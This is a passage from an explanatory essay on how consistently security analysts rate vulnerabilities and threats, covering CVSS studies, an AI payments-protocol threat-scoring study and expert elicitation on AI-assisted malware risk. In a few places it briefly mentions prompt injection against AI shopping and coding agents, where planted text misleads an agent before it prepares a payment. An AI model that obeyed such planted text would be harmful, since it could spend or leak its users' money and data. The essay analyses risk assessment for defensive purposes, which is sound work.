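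| Rating | Flaw | How people answered | Finn's coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack Vector | Chrome | About 70% network, 30% local | 0.33 |
| Attack Vector | Acrobat | About 60% local, 40% network | 0.21 |
| Attack Vector | Banking app | About 60% network, nearly 30% adjacent network | 0.75 |
| User Interaction | Scripting through a prepared link | 76% required | 0.25 |
| User Interaction | Scripting stored on a page | 58% required | 0.02 |
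| Scope | Five of the flaws | About 60% unchanged, 40% changed | 0.04–0.08 |

The banking app's coefficient is higher mainly because "network" and "adjacent network" are neighboring grades. One participant wrote about Scope, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses."

People disagreed about the stored cross-site scripting flaw because the victim only has to visit an ordinary page. The official examples count the visit as user interaction, but 42% of participants didn't choose that answer. A similar question for coding agents is whether a developer's routine request to look at a bug report counts as user interaction. Microsoft's published criteria can rate a flaw Critical or Important depending on whether the user has to act.

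These disagreements don't always change the severity band. The official ratings for Chrome and Acrobat differ only in Attack Vector, which produces scores of 8.8 and 7.8, both High. For the stored scripting flaw, every combination of answers on User Interaction and Scope gives a score between 4.6 and 6.4, which is Medium. But answering "changed" for Scope on the Chrome flaw raises its score from 8.8 to 9.6, which is Critical.

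Under CVSS, security deficiencies that do no damage should get a severity of None, but fewer than 10% of participants rated them that way. One participant thought the cookie or version problem deserved a Low score and arbitrarily picked "physical" access to get it. A score produced this way reflects the analyst's first impression, even though a formula calculates it.

People matched the official answers more often when they consulted the documentation during the task, but their years of using CVSS had no measurable effect. About 30% had never read the documentation.

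Wunder and colleagues chose ratings they expected to cause disagreement, and their participants knew less about each flaw than they would at work, where colleagues often check scores. Their results therefore probably overstate how much everyday scores vary. But official bodies also disagree. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines cases in which the US national vulnerability database and the organizations that issue CVEs scored the same flaw differently.

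### The same people nine months later

Nine months after the survey, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, mixed in with two that were new to them.

| Flaw | Same severity | Lower | Higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored scripting | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Revealed software version | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Acrobat | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing cookie protection | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 67 | 24 | 27 |

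In 51 of 118 cases (43%), the person moved the flaw to a different severity band. Wunder and colleagues' headline figure is higher, at 68%, because they count people who changed at least one of their two ratings. Ratings rose about as often as they fell, so the changes look more like noise than like people learning to rate more strictly. The researchers had again picked the harder cases, such as Acrobat instead of Chrome.

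Some of the disagreement between analysts may come from each analyst's own inconsistency. Mell (2021), in *The Generation of Software Security Scoring Systems Leveraging Human Expert Opinion*, had three researchers order 65 CVSS profiles by severity, three times each. Two orderings by the same person conflicted on an average of 440 pairs of profiles, and orderings by different people conflicted on 622. None of the three was an experienced vulnerability analyst, but the results suggest that having the same person repeat an assessment some weeks later would reveal much of the disagreement.

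CVSS users seem to know about this inconsistency and use CVSS anyway. Wunder and colleagues report that 85% of participants found it inconsistent, which seems to mean they agreed that scores differ depending on who calculates them. Only about half thought it was too inconsistent, and 80% still found it useful. Using CVSS despite its inconsistency is reasonable for someone who needs a rough common language for severity and doesn't treat a score of 7.8 as a measurement.

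### Eight raters and a payments protocol

Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, found much higher agreement in a study of AI agents. They analyzed the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's system for letting AI shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. They used MAESTRO to list 48 threats and scored them with OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System. It averages a CVSS score with the sum of ten agent factors, such as autonomy, tool use and memory, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1:

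*Score = (CVSS base score + sum of agent factors) ÷ 2 × 0.97*

The 0.97 reflects that the attacks had worked only in demonstrations. One rater scored all the threats. Eight other people from universities and industry then rated a selection of 25, without seeing one another's answers. All eight rated the same five threats, and each half also rated a different ten. For each threat they filled in 11 CVSS ratings and the ten agent factors, from which the researchers calculated the scores and severity bands.

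| Measure of agreement on severity bands | Result | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact agreement between pairs of raters | 0.923 | 0.846–0.980 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, quadratic weights | 0.802 | 0.520–0.978 |
| Gwet's AC2, quadratic weights | 0.984 | 0.963–1.000 |

The raters also matched the original rater's band in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%).

Aviv and colleagues had predicted that the lower end of the interval for AC2, the weighted form of AC1, would be at least 0.61. It easily was, but this was a very easy test because, with quadratic weights on a five-band scale, a disagreement between Medium and High gets about 94% of the credit for full agreement. Two raters who tossed coins to choose between Medium and High would get an AC2 of about 0.9 but an alpha close to zero, so the alpha of 0.80 is much better evidence that these raters really agreed. However, the interval for alpha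 is wide, and its lower end would indicate only moderate agreement. Aviv and colleagues acknowledge that 0.61 isn't a validated cutoff for AC2 and that the weights are generous.

Broad severity bands also help analysts agree, because they can score a threat very differently and still put it in the same band. One threat, the reuse of a payment authorization, has a CVSS score of 8.9 and agent factors that add up to 4, for an overall score of 6.3. If another rater had given it zero on all ten agent factors, the overall score would have been 4.3, and both scores are Medium. Near a boundary, though, a small difference can change the band. The threat most like prompt injection, in which planted text misleads the agent before it prepares a payment, scores 7.2, and lowering a single factor by half a point would move it from High to Medium.

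The 0.923 can't fairly be compared with Wunder and colleagues' coefficients, because those describe single ratings they chose for their difficulty. The figures for whole severity bands are more comparable. Different people agreed 92% of the time in the payments study, while CVSS users agreed with their own earlier ratings only 57% of the time.

### The rubric or the scope

Aviv and colleagues settled many questions before the raters started. They supplied the list of threats, fixed how the agents, merchants and tools were connected for each one, and told raters to assume there were no defenses. Raters practiced on two examples, which didn't count. The rubric included rules for difficult cases, such as counting an agent's unpredictability only if a language model's decision helps the attack succeed.

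The CVSS survey suggests that both scope and rules matter. Participants commented 67 times that they couldn't judge a flaw's impact without more context, such as what data was at risk. Fixing the scope in advance would have addressed many of those comments. But User Interaction drew only three such comments, and people still split almost evenly on how to rate it for the stored scripting flaw, so their difficulty there was with the rule. The payments study used CVSS version 4, which no longer has a Scope rating, so its raters also avoided the worst source of disagreement in the older version.

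The payments study improved the scope and the rules together, so it can't show which produced the agreement. To find out, researchers could give every rater the same rubric but describe the architecture to only half of them.

For coding agents, the decision to assume no defenses matters most, because Willison and Anthropic disagree mainly about how well the defenses work. The scoring system has a term for existing defenses, but Aviv and colleagues set it to 1 for every threat, so no rater had to judge it. Eight people might agree just as closely about a coding agent with no safeguards but disagree widely once someone turned on auto mode.

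A pilot study of another method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), held different things constant. SSVC uses decision trees, in which an analyst's answers about a flaw lead to a decision about how to respond. CERT/CC's *Evaluation of draft trees* describes a test of whether SSVC's designers reached the same decisions on nine vulnerabilities, three of them in safety-critical systems. They agreed beforehand on the evidence for each case but wrote no guidance on how to answer the questions in the tree. This design is better at exposing unclear questions, since disagreements can't be due to missing facts. It is a weak test of how newcomers would do, because the raters had designed the trees.

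Each author decided every case twice, once as the supplier of the software and once as an organization that runs it. SSVC treats these as separate decisions, so a supplier and a customer can reach different answers without either being inconsistent. The CVSS base score doesn't make this distinction. The choice of method also causes disagreement. Koscinski and colleagues found that CVSS, SSVC and EPSS often give conflicting results for the same flaws.

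### Starting from different lists

The payments raters all scored threats that someone else had found. Analysts who build their own threat models can disagree before scoring about which threats to include.

Aviv and colleagues checked their list of 48 threats against the output of STRIDE-GPT, a program that uses a language model to apply STRIDE. They ran it once for each of the five architectures, and it produced 124 threat scenarios. A second language model compared these with the 48 threats, and the researchers checked the matches it proposed.

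| Type of threat | Fully matched | Partly matched | Not found | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading the agent about what the user wants | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Faking who authorized a payment | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Compromised software or sources of trust | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Reusing or confusing transaction records | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Hiding who is responsible | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 19 | 13 | 16 | 48 |

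STRIDE-GPT found 32 of the 48 threats at least in part, and it found no threats outside the original list. Two outside annotators reviewed the 16 it missed and, after resolving one disagreement, judged all 16 to be valid and distinct. The program did best on faked authority, a traditional security problem, and worse on misleading the agent, the category that includes prompt injection.

The overlap might have been smaller if Aviv and colleagues had not given the program the same account of the protocol's stages and security properties that they had used themselves. But a second run might have found more threats. Human teams have overlapped less. The two teams at the vehicle maker had only six of their 19 correct threats in common.

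Analysts can therefore agree closely on scores while producing quite different threat models. If one analyst lists a route by which data can leave and another doesn't, no scoring rubric will reconcile their results. There seems to be no published study in which several professionals independently modeled the same coding agent.

### Experts who compared notes

Experts can differ widely when asked for their own opinions. In *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013), 39 security experts ranked ten attack routes from easiest to hardest. They generally considered one route easy, but their individual rankings of it varied so much that a team consulting a single expert could have received any rank from one to ten.

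Structured elicitation is meant to improve judgments by having experts estimate privately, discuss their reasons, and estimate again. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) used this procedure to ask cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in creating malware with a language model's help. The experts were told which hacking-contest task was the hardest the model could solve, and that the group's chance of success without a model was 25%.

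The experts worked in two separate groups and discussed each task for five minutes. Murray and colleagues published every estimate, so we can calculate how far discussion brought the experts' estimates together. The table shows each group's average before and after discussion and identifies each task by how long the fastest human team needed.

| Hardest task the model can solve | Group A | Group B | Gap between groups, in points |
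| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 minutes | 30.0% → 28.3% | 41.8% → 27.0% | 11.8 → 1.3 |
| 42 minutes | 43.0% → 41.5% | 27.4% → 27.7% | 15.6 → 13.8 |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40.0% → 39.0% | 30.0% → 30.0% | 10.0 → 9.0 |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 51.7% → 58.3% | 33.5% → 33.0% | 18.2 → 25.3 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70.0% → 71.7% | 37.5% → 38.0% | 32.5 → 33.7 |

Discussion brought estimates within each group closer together. On the first task, one member of Group B lowered an estimate from 75% to 30%. On the four-hour task, Group A's estimates ranged from 40% to 60% before discussion and from 55% to 60% afterward, while both remaining members of Group B settled on 33%. But the two groups' estimates moved further apart on that task, and on the hardest task Group A's final estimate was nearly twice Group B's.

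Group A settled on the argument that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. Group B argued instead that contest tasks are tidy and isolated, while real malware has to handle many connected problems. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard the task was to how well it represented a real network.

The exercise was small, with seven experts on the first two tasks and five on the rest, so replacing a few participants could have changed the pattern. Participants also asked what defenses the victim had and how long the criminals could take, and Murray and colleagues noticed that they were answering under different assumptions. More precise wording would have removed some of the disagreement, but it wouldn't have settled whether contest results are good evidence about real crime. That question closely resembles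 the question of whether 720 failed injections in a test are good evidence about real attackers.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a larger exercise, in which nine experts estimated how AI would change the risk of ransomware for small companies. Their estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than for the probability that a step would succeed. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. The result suggests that experts could still disagree widely about how many people will attempt prompt injection, even if testing established how often attempts succeed.

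The experts' confidence was an unreliable guide to how close their estimates were to the group average. Experts who allow for the chance that their colleagues are right should give wider ranges the further their estimates are from that average. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38, ranging from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts apparently gave narrow ranges even when their estimates were far from the average.

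The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, possibly only because the same model produced all five sets of estimates. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The risk model multiplies the estimates together, so these differences led to a much smaller increase in total risk, in some cases less than a tenth of the increase calculated from the human estimates.

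### Agreement without accuracy

On the hardest task, members of Group A nearly all settled on about 72%, and members of Group B on about 38%. At least one group must have been far from the correct figure, but anyone observing only that group would have seen experts in close agreement.

Disagreement limits accuracy because when two ratings of the same flaw differ, at most one can be right. CVSS users changed the severity band in 43% of repeat ratings, so on average at most about 78% of their ratings could have been correct, even if every unchanged rating was right. By the same reasoning, the maximum for the payments raters is about 96%. This doesn't establish a minimum for either group, because raters who agree can all be wrong.

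Whether an answer is correct also depends on the standard used. Wunder and colleagues used the official CVSS guidance, which limits the Availability rating to the performance and operation of the affected component. When asked what the rating covers, only 38% of participants gave that answer, while 57% included access to data. A company that can't reach its data might prefer the majority's definition.

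Raters who use the same formula can agree and still be wrong. The reused payment authorization had a CVSS score of 8.9, which is High, but the AI scoring system lowered it to Medium because few of the agent factors applied. An attacker who reuses a payment authorization does the same damage whether or not the attack depends on an agent's autonomy. Even if all eight raters had filled in the form perfectly, that would not be evidence that it is sensible to average the CVSS score with the agent-factor score.

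Researchers can check likelihood scores against records of real attacks, as the developers of EPSS do. Mell writes that nobody can generally prove a security scoring system accurate, because there is no ground truth to check it against. This is too pessimistic for likelihood but closer to the truth for severity, which depends partly on what people value.

Even after an attack, analysts may not agree on what it did. In *An Empirical Study on Using Large Language Models to Analyze Software Supply Chain Security Failures* (2023), pairs of trained analysts, most of them students, classified past attacks on the software supply chain. Their agreement on the attacks' impacts was low, with a kappa of only 0.34, and the researchers accepted either analyst's answer. The unauthorized Cline release would be just as hard to classify, since people already disagree about how to describe its harm. Analysts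 would have to agree on how bad such incidents were before they could check a threat model's impact ratings against them.
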